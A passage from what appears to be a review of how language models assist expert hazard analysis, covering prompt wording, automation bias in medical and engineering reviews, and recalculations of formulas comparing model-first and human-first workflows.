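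Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared hazard analyses and safety goals written by models with those written by experienced engineers. Choosing between direction and review requires comparing two ways for people to use a model, which Seldon did not do. Siddique similarly criticises the field for measuring accuracy without formalising the interaction between expert and model.

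### How a narrower question affects the answer

Direction also includes the wording of each question. Qi and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on 38 commands from the electricity system. They asked ChatGPT for the unsafe forms of each command once with each kind of prompt, which gave 114 sets of entries.

The plain prompt followed no guideline. The general prompt followed advice that would suit any subject, giving the model the role of a safety expert and asking for specific answers without redundancy. The STPA-specific prompt named the command, its sender and its receiver, and asked for every type of unsafe control action with its context and its link to a hazard.

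For each set, the researchers measured breadth by counting the correct entries, and relevance by calculating the share of all entries that were correct.

| Comparison | Correct entries per command | Share of entries that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt against plain prompt | +1.3 (not significant) | +3 points (not significant) |
| STPA-specific against plain prompt | −0.2 (not significant) | +9 points |
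| STPA-specific against general prompt | −1.5 | +6 points |

Suppose the general prompt yields ten entries for a command, eight of them correct. With the average differences in the table, the STPA-specific prompt would yield about 7.6 entries, 6.5 of them correct. The engineer would have about one fewer wrong entry to delete but would lose one and a half correct ones. Over the 38 commands, the measured loss was 57 correct entries.

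The general prompt was arguably better if someone had time to read the longer lists, because a reader can usually delete a wrong entry in a moment, while a hazard missing from the list may never get a safeguard. But the count doesn't show how many distinct hazards the entries cover, so some of the 57 may be variations on hazards already in the shorter lists.

The evidence that direction reduces breadth is also much weaker than the evidence that it adds relevance. The plausible loss ranges from almost nothing to three entries per command, and the STPA-specific prompt lost almost no breadth compared with the plain prompt. The plausible gain in relevance over the plain prompt is 5 to 13 points. All 38 commands come from three diagrams of one system, so the result may not apply to other systems.

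Qi and colleagues suspect that the constraints made ChatGPT more conservative. A prompt with a fixed set of slots may also lead the model to give only one entry per slot, even where a command could be unsafe in several contexts.

They also varied the amount of detail in the control structure diagrams and found no significant effect on breadth or relevance. However, they had only five commands from the simplest diagrams, and the plausible range for the difference between the simplest and most detailed diagrams runs from about two fewer correct entries to almost three more. That range is wide enough to include an effect larger than the one they found for prompts.

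### Prompts that ask for breadth

An expert can direct a model more tightly without narrowing the search, by telling it to look widely. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They prompted GPT-4o to consider indirect and less common stakeholders, then worked from each stakeholder to losses and from each loss to hazards. This produced 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

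Hong and colleagues say that without such a systematic analysis they would not have anticipated one of the hazards, that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The model then merged the 1,159 hazards into 50 under human supervision. When a model can list so many hazards so easily, the expert's work shifts from finding hazards to merging and selecting them, and a rare hazard can be lost in a merger. Hong and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and don't compare it with another way of working.

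Fujiwara, Banno and Okada (2026) also got a broader analysis by giving the model a structure to follow, in *Prototype of a Generative AI-Based Analogy Application for Human Error Case Analysis*. Their method, PromptWeave, is for investigating past accidents, so it isn't strictly hazard analysis. It directs ChatGPT-5.2 to examine the person and the task first, then equipment, surroundings and rules, and finally the organisation. The model has to consider ten categories of cause and may not use phrases such as "carelessness" or "lack of attention", which blame a person and end the inquiry.

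One study compared PromptWeave with a single plain prompt on 121 industrial accidents. In the median case, the plain prompt covered 40% of the factors that experts had identified. PromptWeave covered all of them in all 121 cases. The share of countermeasures that would change behaviour, rather than warn people to take care, rose from 32% with the plain prompt to 84% with PromptWeave.

Perfect scores in every case call for some suspicion, because several of the measures reward what the prompts require. One measures how evenly an analysis covers the ten categories that the model was instructed to use. Fujiwara and colleagues had also revised the prompts repeatedly until the output was as deep as expert analysis, and they don't state whether they used the same accidents for that work. A more modest conclusion is that a model spreads its search more widely when instructed to. That fits the result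 of the prompt experiment, in which the model produced the particular format that the STPA-specific template required.

### Does the exchange change the expert's thinking?

Fujiwara and colleagues built PromptWeave to widen the analyst's own thinking. Six safety practitioners from railway, manufacturing and medical organisations scored the written output, and the researchers interpret the high scores as a sign that analysts had absorbed the model's analogies into their reasoning. The data can't show this because the study didn't test how analysts reasoned before and after using PromptWeave.

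One of their measures, how much of the model's output people revised, extended or rejected, comes closer. The figure fell from 68% with the plain prompt to 43% with PromptWeave, within the 30% to 60% target they had set. A lower figure could mean the output was better or people questioned it less. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge a risk of "cognitive lock-in", in which strong guidance narrows an analyst's thinking to particular interpretations.

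An older study, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), describes more directly what the exchange does for an expert. It proposes co-hazard analysis, in which the model suggests lines of inquiry and the analyst decides what to do with them. Diemert and Weber described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT, from a plain tank to one with valves and a heat exchanger. They then asked it 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C.

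The two researchers, both experienced users of STPA, classified every word of the answers. Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something wrong. The share of wrong words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex one, which was still far simpler than most industrial systems.

Diemert and Weber found that reading ChatGPT's explanations made them think critically and often led to insights that were not in its answer, even when the explanation was wrong. In one answer, ChatGPT claimed that the inlet valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water. An analyst who objects that incoming water cools the tank might then ask what happens when the valve fails to open.

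If this effect is common, accuracy scores understate the benefit of direction, because some of it never appears in the model's text. But the evidence for the effect comes from the impressions of two researchers who were checking every word. An engineer who has to review forty answers in a morning may not stop to object.

### What the person directing the model leaves out

Qi and colleagues hoped that a model would identify risks documented in the literature that an analyst overlooks. It can do so only if the question does not exclude those risks.

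In early trials, Diemert and Weber found that ChatGPT identified dangers they had not listed, such as the water in the tank freezing. For the experiment itself, they added the sentence "There are no more dangerous events" to the description, which was a sensible way to keep 78 answers comparable. An engineer who adds the same sentence to keep the answers tidy excludes every hazard outside the original list, and the finished analysis does not show which others the model would have identified.

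The wording of a question can unintentionally have the same effect. If an engineer asks how late braking could cause a collision with the obstacle ahead, the answer will probably be about that obstacle. When Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT an open question about accidents involving emergency braking, its answer included the vehicle behind, which was missing from the grid of 972 combinations in the first section.

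A model also tends to follow a frame that contains mistakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes, for an engineer to choose from. Their list of hazards included several from other examples in the *STPA Handbook*, such as a satellite that can't collect data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 addressed these stray hazards, including one about a communication error on the satellite.

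The reviewers rated all 22 suggestions as correct and useful, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the rating by arguing that a scenario need only lead to a listed hazard. That is true under the method's rules, but a satellite's radio has no bearing on wheel brakes. The overall scores, 78% useful for the control actions and 98% for the scenarios, therefore partly measure agreement with the frame. They also can't show which hazards the 100 suggestions missed. Someone could also exploit the model's tendency to follow its frame. Tetteh and colleagues' list of hazards for their own STPA tool includes a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

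An AI assistant adds less to a hazard analysis when it tends to miss the same hazards as the person using it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant finds 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the hazards, so together they find 94%. More generally, the total is 80% plus 20% times the chance that the assistant finds a hazard the person missed. If that chance is 35% instead of 70%, the total is 87%. If the assistant only answers questions about hazards the person already has in mind, the chance is close to zero and the total stays near 80%. The assistant could still find 70% of all hazards in that case, because the person could have found the same ones, so its own score doesn't measure how much it adds.

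A program can remove some of the director's influence by asking the model the same narrow question about every case. Raeisdanaei and colleagues took the hazards and losses of five example systems from the handbook and asked the model, for each of 75 pairs, whether the hazard could lead to the loss. The model found every link recorded in the handbook and proposed some that were not there. One of these connected needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with injury to a patient or non-patient, which is plainly correct. Nobody had to guess which pairs were worth asking about, but the question did not let the model suggest new hazards or losses, which still came from a list that people had written.

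## What do experts miss when they review a model's draft?

A model's draft may narrow what an engineer looks for, just as an engineer's question can narrow what a model looks for. Researchers have measured part of this effect, mostly in medicine, and found that specialists who see a wrong suggestion sometimes abandon a correct judgment. How often this happens differs widely between studies. No one seems to have measured the part that matters most in hazard analysis, which is how many missing hazards reviewers overlook because they started from a draft.

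### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine reports, or doesn't report, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists first described it in aviation. It can make a reviewer accept a wrong entry or overlook a hazard that the model didn't list.

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgments. In the SAFARI case of the car at the junction, the experts rated controllability 1 and a model rated it 3. Suppose a reviewer working alone would have chosen 1, but sees the model's 3 first and settles on 2. The reviewer has corrected only half of the model's error, so the three scores total 9 instead of 8 and the hazard gets ASIL C instead of B.

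Psychologists measure this pull as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. In the example it is (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research that moving about halfway is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way. Anchoring does harm when bad advice gets nearly as much weight as good advice.

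### Four ways a draft could narrow a review

Siddique hypothesizes four ways in which a model's draft could make a safety reviewer find less. He derives them from research on automation and human judgment, and he acknowledges that the values he gives them do not come from measurements of safety engineers at work.

Experts can miss hazards that fall outside the draft's categories. Siddique gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people at home. A model trained on general robotics literature might sort the hazards into mechanical failures and collisions. A reviewer can easily add another collision to that list, but may not think of the ways a person with dementia could misunderstand the robot.

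The draft also draws reviewers' effort into checking the hazards it lists. Checking forty rows takes a predictable amount of time, and the reviewer can see progress, while a search for missing hazards has no clear end and may turn up nothing. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying what the model listed and the rest on their own exploration, but he gives no data for that split.

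Engineers may start to doubt hazards they found that the model didn't list. When an engineer and a model name the same hazard, their agreement seems to confirm it. An engineer who thinks of a hazard missing from the draft has to trust that idea even though the model has processed far more safety analyses than any one person, and may drop the idea.

Finally, managers may cut the time allowed for the analysis. If a draft appears within minutes, 40 hours can look excessive, and in Siddique's example the manager allows 24. The finished table doesn't show that the search was shorter, so the manager gets no warning against cutting the time again.

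Siddique combines the four effects in equations that predict large losses, but a draft could also prompt reviewers to consider more than they otherwise would. Diemert and Weber found that even ChatGPT's wrong explanations gave them useful ideas. Only measurement can show whether the losses outweigh the gains, and the most relevant measurements come from hospitals and laboratories.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

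Rosbach and colleagues showed 28 pathology experts images of tissue and asked what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure to know whether they can rely on a genetic test of the sample. The experts first judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, an image detector rather than a language model, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

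The AI's predictions reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. These switches overturned a correct judgment more often (38 times) than they corrected a mistake (29 times).

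The 38 overturned judgments are 7% of the 560 aided estimates, which is close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. But this error could occur only when the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. That excludes many of the 560 estimates, so the rate among the rest must have been higher.

However, some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and the experiment had no group that judged the images a second time without the AI. The lack of such a group also affects the measure of anchoring. For a given first estimate, a prediction 10 points higher went with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. Part of that link could arise because the expert, on looking again, responded to the same features of the image as the AI. The link was weaker when the prediction was poor, but it did not disappear.

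The 4.4 points became 4.8 with the countdown and 4.1 without it. In each condition, 19 of 280 judgments were overturned. The overturned judgments missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 widely scattered cases in each condition, the difference may be chance. Hurried experts leaned on the advice a little more, which gives some support to Siddique's worry about managers who cut time, although a ten-second countdown is a poor stand-in for the loss of two working days.

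### Physicians and language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that looks up medical literature and cites it. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their own answer.

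Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%).

Physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, but in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the citations may not be the cause, because physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the citations supported it. The result still deserves attention in safety engineering, since a model can attach a genuine clause of a standard to any row, including a wrong one.

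Other experiments produced much higher and much lower rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

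By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). Only 12 of these met the strict definition of adopting an AI error, but the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists adopted about one in ten of its errors. A low rate of harm per decision may therefore reflect the model's accuracy more than the care of the people checking it.

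Physicians can also make too little use of a good model. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. In a hazard review, the same reluctance to rely on the model would lead an engineer to delete valid rows.

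Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Because the loss he reports is tied to a type of task, the experiment mainly shows that people don't reliably notice when a task is too hard for the model. Siddique instead treats it as evidence that how people work with AI determines whether it helps.

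In the medical experiments, the AI answered each question and the expert knew which question to consider, so the experiments measure errors of commission. A hazard reviewer also has to notice questions that the draft never raised, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Do specialists resist in their own field?

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. In five of the studies that found bias, the participants were crowd workers, paid online for small tasks, who judged such things as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave specialists a task unrelated to their jobs. Three had specialists do their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no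 bias also had specialists do their own kind of work.

Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the measured bias comes from people who have no reason to check carefully. That is a good argument against applying results from crowd workers to safety engineers, who have professional reasons to check. But the inference rests on a few studies that differ in many ways, and the counts are slightly inconsistent, since the three groups of studies with bias add up to ten.

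The pathologists and the dermatology physicians were also working in their own fields, and both gave up correct judgments. The problem was far smaller among them than among the inexperienced radiologists, so being a specialist probably reduces it without removing it.

However, most of the studies in the survey that found bias involved predictions from incomplete information, and an engineer makes the same kind of prediction when asking what could go wrong with an unbuilt car. Ziadeh and Knoche also describe users who tire of searching through text or images and look only at what the AI has highlighted. In a hazard review, this is close to an error of omission.

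### Reviews of drafted hazard analyses

Three projects have had safety experts review a model's draft. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, describe an automatic pipeline for HARA, which the same group put through two rounds of expert review. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, developed LASAR, the HARA assistant from the small case study mentioned in the previous section. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT assess the risks of four kinds of machine under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety.

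| Review | What the experts did | Missing hazards | Unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA pipeline, nine outside experts | Commented on 20 finished events | They pointed out some, without a count | None |
| HARA pipeline, four company engineers | Supplied failure modes and scenarios, then judged the safety goals | The set-up did not test for them | None, but the company had its own earlier HARA |
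| LASAR | Checked the model's choice of driving situations and its ratings | They could restore a situation that the model had set aside | None described |
| ISO 12100 workflow | Corrected the output until it matched published answers | They could tell the model to add them | None described |

The HARA pipeline's only input is a description of the function, in this case a system that steers a car around an obstacle. GPT-4 lists the malfunctions, invents 20 road layouts, and combines the two into scenarios that could end in harm. It then rates the severity and writes safety goals. Finally, without any engineer having intervened, it picks 20 representative events for people to read.

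In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) sent the 20 events to nine experts from three companies, who averaged more than ten years of experience. The experts returned 71 comments. Most of the published examples correct something already written in the draft. One expert noticed that a truck was approaching in one cell and stationary in the next, and others found overlapping safety goals or severity ratings without a proper reason.

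Some comments were about gaps. One expert asked whether the analysis covered sharp turns, where an unwanted manoeuvre could make the car unstable. Another found it hard to judge completeness and asked whether anyone had used a systematic approach. So experienced reviewers do look beyond the rows they are given, at least when they have a checklist that includes whether all relevant hazardous events are present, as these reviewers did.

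Nouri and colleagues couldn't measure how often the experts noticed missing hazards, because they had no independent list of hazards to compare with the experts' comments. The model had also chosen the 20 events, so a hazard that seemed to be missing might have been in the full analysis. The researchers suspect that scenarios were dropped during this final selection. They didn't tell the experts whether a person or a model had written the analysis. That made the review fairer, but the result can't show how engineers treat a draft they know came from a model.

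In the second round, four engineers tried the tool on a new function at their own company. They chose the failure modes and scenarios themselves, so they partly directed the model. The researchers could compare the output with the company's existing HARA, and they report that the experts found the safety requirements comparable to human ones. This overall impression comes from interviews and doesn't show which hazards either version lacked.

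With LASAR, the model first sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and engineers check the sorting. They also change or approve the ratings the model proposes. Checking the situations marked irrelevant protects against omissions, but only for situations in the catalogue.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* reports that engineers felt more confident in the quality of the result, but confidence is weak evidence here. The pathologists' average confidence also rose with the AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, and Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who felt surer of an aided estimate had relied more on the AI.

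The machinery study reports that ChatGPT's answers fully agreed with the correct ones on all four machines. The answers were performance levels, which run from a to e and set how dependable a protective function must be. For example, a motorised gate that could crush someone gets level c because the injury would be serious, but people are seldom in the way and can usually step aside. Experts compared ChatGPT's output with the published levels, which a consultant wouldn't have for a new machine, and told it what was wrong until everything matched. Because they continued until they reached complete agreement, that result doesn't measure how good their review was.

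The study's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people questioning it. An expert who knows the right answer and keeps correcting the model gives it even stronger cues. The experts rated the workflow 4.95 out of 5 for saving time and 4.7 for accuracy, but Iyenghar recruited at least some of them from the company where she works.

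### When a draft is worth reviewing

One advantage of reviewing a draft is that it can save time. Nouri and colleagues say that their pipeline produces a HARA in less than a day, compared with months for people. That day doesn't include the experts' review, so the true saving is smaller. In medicine, help from a model has sometimes slowed the work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

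Reviewers are also good at catching visible errors. The nine experts found plenty to correct, and careful reading was enough to catch some of the errors, such as the truck that was both moving and stationary. If a model produces a usable first draft and people reliably remove its mistakes, a small team may finish an analysis it would otherwise have postponed.

Whether this leaves the team better off depends on how often the model is right when the reviewer is wrong. In the dermatology study, the model was right 171 times when the physicians had been wrong, and wrong only 48 times when they had been right. The physicians followed the model in 64% of the first group and 35% of the second, which raised their accuracy by 12 points. If a weaker model reversed the two counts and the physicians behaved the same way, they would gain about 31 correct answers and lose about 61, lowering their accuracy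 by 4 points.

Models for hazard analysis may be on the wrong side of that balance for some tasks. In the HAZOP test that gave four models the same plant drawing, at most 37% of the scenarios were valid. However, a wrong scenario in a worksheet often does no harm beyond the time needed to delete it, while a wrong answer to a medical question replaces a right one. The arithmetic therefore applies better to ratings, where the model's number can replace the expert's, than to lists of scenarios.

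Expert review may work best for routine systems. Before building the pipeline, Nouri and colleagues asked the model to analyse two functions from their names alone. For automatic emergency braking, which has many public documents, the model gave sensible hazards at the right level of detail. For the less familiar evasive steering function, it gave incorrect results. A company that has built a similar system can also compare the draft with its old analyses and incident reports.

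Engineers may call a system routine because its parts are routine. The anti-theft device in the rental cars was an ordinary product, but it became hazardous because customers took the cars on ferries. A model with extensive information about such devices would probably list their usual hazards well, and a reviewer who knows the devices equally well would probably approve the list, even if it omitted ferries. Review is safest when the surroundings and users are as familiar as the device.

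### Remedies and their costs

Asking the model to explain itself is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is poor. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. The dermatology study suggests the same is true of citations. Explanations are still useful when they state the model's assumptions. All four company engineers who tried the HARA pipeline read these assumptions to understand its output, and reviewers can at least challenge an assumption that is written down.

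Experienced reviewers help more than inexperienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the AI from 0 to 1 and sorted experts into four bands of experience. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up, so it was about 0.18 lower in the most experienced band than in the least. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised study of residents in breast imaging, found a stronger effect. The odds of automation bias at the higher level of training were about a tenth of those at the lower level, but only about 20 residents took part. Senior engineers are scarce, and a company that adopts AI drafting to make up for the shortage will be tempted to give the review to juniors.

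Reviewers also need enough time, but removing time pressure would have a modest benefit at best: Rosbach and colleagues' measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. Training may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work in which physicians seemed to benefit more from a model after training in how to use AI, though that finding concerns their overall performance rather than the errors they missed.

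A company can also keep the model from shortening its own list. When some of the pipeline's safety goals proved irrelevant, Nouri and colleagues considered having the model filter them out, but left that to people because the model might remove relevant ones. One of the engineers preferred too many options to too few for the same reason. Reviewers then have more to read, which leaves them less time to look for hazards that are not on any list.

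The best-supported remedy is to require experts to form their own answer before they see the draft. Siddique cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that measures that force people to think before they accept advice significantly reduced over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a hypothesis, and that forming one first can make their decisions more accurate.

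Requiring people to answer before they see the model's answer doesn't always stop them from deferring to it when it's wrong. All the physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues had to answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. The study had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it can't show how many more correct answers the physicians would have given up without the requirement.

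The time it takes a reviewer to answer before seeing the model's answer depends on the question. An engineer can write down a controllability rating in a minute before uncovering the model's, and the model still saves the work of drafting the row. This would probably protect ratings against anchoring, but the engineer has already read which hazard the row covers. To keep the draft from influencing the search for missing hazards, the engineer would have to list hazards before seeing any rows, and the more thorough that list is, the less time the draft saves.

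## Does it matter whether the expert or the model goes first?

In theory, the order matters a lot. Siddique calculates that an engineer who reviews a language model's draft identifies 68% of a system's hazards, while one who finishes an analysis first and then asks the model for gaps identifies 90%. But he chose the inputs for illustration, and the comparison gives the second engineer more time. Experiments in medicine have found that order has a smaller effect, and in one of them results were slightly better when the AI went first.

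### A formula for each arrangement

Siddique's formulas estimate each arrangement's average coverage (its expected coverage). They use the following quantities, with simpler letters than in the paper.

| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance that one expert, working alone with enough time, finds a given hazard | 0.85 |
| m | Chance that the model finds it | 0.65 |
| k | Number of experts | 1 (3 in the independent arrangement) |
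| f | Share of hazards a reviewer can still think of after seeing the draft's categories | 0.8 |
| e | Share of the reviewer's effort that goes into looking for missing hazards | 0.3 |
| d | Share of their own finds that reviewers keep when the model did not list them | 0.7 |
| t | Share of the usual time that managers still allow | 0.6 |
| r | Share of hazards for which experts and model tend to have the same blind spots | 0.3 |
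| s | Chance that everyone misses such a hazard | 0.4 |
| b | Chance of an error where safety reasoning and clerical work meet | 0.03 |
| p | Share of hazards exposed to that error | 0.5 |
| a | Chance that the expert accepts a correct suggestion from the model | 0.7 |
| v | How far the expert's finished list narrows the model's search | 0.3 |

Siddique says these values represent a plausible, moderate effect and no one has measured how a draft affects safety engineers. Even h and m depend on a system's true number of hazards, which nobody knows.

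| Arrangement | Expected coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model-first | m + (1 − m) × [1 − (1 − f × e × d × t × h)^k] | 0.68 |
| Independent | 1 − r × s − (1 − r) × (1 − h)^k × (1 − m) | 0.88 |
| Clerical | h × (1 − b × p) | 0.84 |
| Human-first | h + (1 − h) × a × (1 − v) × m | 0.90 |

Suppose a system has 100 hazards. In the model-first arrangement, the draft contains 65 of them, and the reviewer keeps them all under the formula's assumptions. The reviewer's chance of finding each of the other 35 is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.086. That adds three hazards, for a total of 68, whereas the same expert working alone would have found 85.

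When the expert goes first, they find 85 of the 100 hazards. The model could find about ten of the remaining 15 (65%), but seeing the expert's list reduces that to about seven. The expert accepts 70% of those, which raises the total by about five, to 90.

The independent formula first subtracts the 12 hazards that everyone misses (0.3 × 0.4). Three experts and a model working separately find nearly all the others, for a total of 88. In the clerical arrangement, the expert's total falls from 85 hazards to 84 because of a few errors in paperwork that turned out to involve safety reasoning.

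Siddique also breaks down the loss from having the model go first. If a draft had no effect on its reviewer, the two together would find 94.8% of hazards. The draft's categories lower this to 88.8%, the shift of effort into checking lowers it to 72.1%, doubts about unlisted hazards lower it to 70.0%, and the time cut lowers it to 68.0%. The time cut has a small effect here because it comes last, when the reviewer is already adding little. Applied first, it would lower the total by about 12 points. The shift of effort into checking causes the largest loss in any order, since its factor of 0.3 is the smallest of the four.

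### Checking the arithmetic

The four results follow from Siddique's formulas, but recalculation shows problems with some of his other claims. The recalculated figures below use his formulas but do not appear in his paper.

Siddique calculates how good the model must be for model-first to match an expert working alone. If c = f × e × d × t = 0.1008, then m must be at least h × (1 − c) / (1 − c × h). The paper gives this threshold as 0.74, but its own values give 0.764 / 0.914, or about 0.84. A model that found 74% of hazards would bring the total to only 76%, compared with the expert's 85%.

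The threshold of 0.74 would be right if reviewers kept about half of their ability to find missing hazards, but with Siddique's values they keep only a tenth. He suggests that independent assessors use this threshold to decide whether a model-first analysis is acceptable, so they would accept analyses that, under his own assumptions, are worse than unaided work.

The independent arrangement uses three experts, but Siddique compares the result with what one expert would find. With one expert, the formula gives 0.843, slightly less than the expert's 0.85. With three, coverage would fall by only about 0.15 percentage points if the model found nothing. The advantage over the baseline therefore comes from the two extra experts.

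An independent model may still be useful to a single expert, because the formula also treats the baseline inconsistently. One expert plus a model that finds nothing should give 0.85, but the formula gives 0.775 because it subtracts 12 points for shared blind spots that the baseline ignores. An independent model adds about 7 points to 0.775.

The paper's figure for the clerical arrangement is also slightly off. If b rises to 0.15 because people let the model do some of the safety reasoning, the formula gives 0.79, not the 0.80 the paper reports.

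### How much of the difference is time?

The model-first result includes a 40% cut in the expert's time, from 40 hours to 24 in Siddique's example, while the human-first result includes no cut. The paper acknowledges that time pressure also applies to the expert's first pass in the human-first arrangement, but the formula has no term for it. The last two columns below remove this difference by applying the 40% cut to every arrangement or to none.

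| Arrangement | Siddique's result | Recalculated, 40 hours for all | Recalculated, 24 hours for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert without a model | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Model-first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Human-first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Independent, one expert | Not given | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Independent, three experts | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Clerical | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

When everyone has 40 hours, human-first still leads model-first by 20 points. When everyone has 24 hours, human-first falls just behind model-first, and both do better than an expert without a model. So, by these formulas, a company that will pay for only 24 hours regardless has no reason to prefer human-first. The human-first expert needs about 37 hours to beat an unaided expert who has 40.

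Siddique expects independent teams to lose only about 15% of their time, because he thinks the arrangement helps managers see why the teams need enough time. That is a guess about managers, and his published result for the arrangement doesn't include even this smaller cut.

The formulas also assume that an expert given 60% of the time finds 60% as many hazards. A search usually finds the easy hazards early, so the expert probably finds fewer in the last 16 hours than in the first 16. If the expert instead finds the same fraction of the remaining hazards each hour, one who would find 85% in 40 hours would find 68% in 24, and human-first would reach about 0.78 against 0.71 for model-first. Human-first would still lead, but by a third of the margin Siddique calculates. How much less an expert finds when managers cut the schedule is therefore as important as the order of work.

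### What happens as models improve?

Better models help the model-first arrangement most, because nearly all of its coverage comes from the draft. The next table varies m and keeps Siddique's other values, including the shorter schedule that applies only to model-first.

| Share of hazards the model finds | Model-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
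| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Having the model go first works better than having the expert go first once the model finds about 91% of hazards. Reviewers might check a very good model's draft less carefully, but even if they found no hazards missing from it, the threshold would rise only to about 92%.

The crossing depends on the assumption that the human-first expert rejects 30% of the model's correct suggestions, while the model-first reviewer never deletes a correct entry. If the reviewer also deleted 30% of correct entries, model-first could never exceed 70%, even with a perfect model. If the human-first expert accepted every correct suggestion and the model searched as freely as it would alone, human-first would stay ahead until the model found everything.

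People probably reject more suggestions when they have to add each one to their own list than when they have to strike out rows already there. Some difference between the two arrangements is therefore reasonable, but a difference between 70% and 100% is hard to defend without data.

It is also unclear where current models fall in the table. Studies of hazard analysis mostly report the share of a model's entries that are valid, which is weak evidence about m. For the newest models, m may well be above 0.65, but estimating it at 0.91 would require a list of hazards complete enough to show which 9% the model missed.

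### What the formulas leave out

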